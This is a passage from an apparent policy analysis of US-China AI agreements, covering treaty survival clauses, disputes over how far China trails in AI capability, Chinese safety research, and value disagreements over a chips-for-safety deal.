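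However, a survival clause cannot preserve a government's reason to comply. In the earlier worked example, the AI promise held only because a government that cheated would also lose trade. Once the trade terms lapsed, the promise would still be legally binding, but a government would gain by breaking it. A government that had accepted burdensome limits in return for lower tariffs would also refuse to keep those limits after losing the tariff cuts. The clause therefore suits incident reporting, which both sides want anyway. For more burdensome commitments, a notice period of perhaps a year would be easier to accept and would give the governments time to negotiate a replacement.

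### Disagreements about facts and values

Evidence could settle some of these disputes. McGuire put China eight months behind in May. Bloomberg Intelligence found in October that China's best models were about 3 per cent behind on benchmarks, down from 9 per cent in May, China Daily reports. The two measures are not directly comparable, because a small difference in scores can take many months to close. Analysts also disagree about how quickly Chinese chipmakers will improve and whether Beijing would pay for American chips.

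How seriously China takes AI risk is also partly a factual question. Thorbecke cites research by the group Concordia AI showing that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results alongside any release in the past year. Leicht and Singer expect Beijing to soften its rejection of a slowdown if Chinese companies find dangerous behaviour in their own models. That would weaken McGuire's claim that only American pressure or a catastrophe can change China's position.

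Some disagreements would remain even with perfect information. Suppose inspectors could detect every secret training run, and a deal trading chips for safety would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe but let China catch up with the United States. Someone who fears catastrophe most would sign. McGuire might still refuse, because he also wants to deny China the military and economic gains that would come with catching up. Chinese leaders might refuse the reverse deal, in which they accepted second place for the same reduction in risk. Better inspection would also not answer Thorbecke's objection to bartering over such dangers at all.
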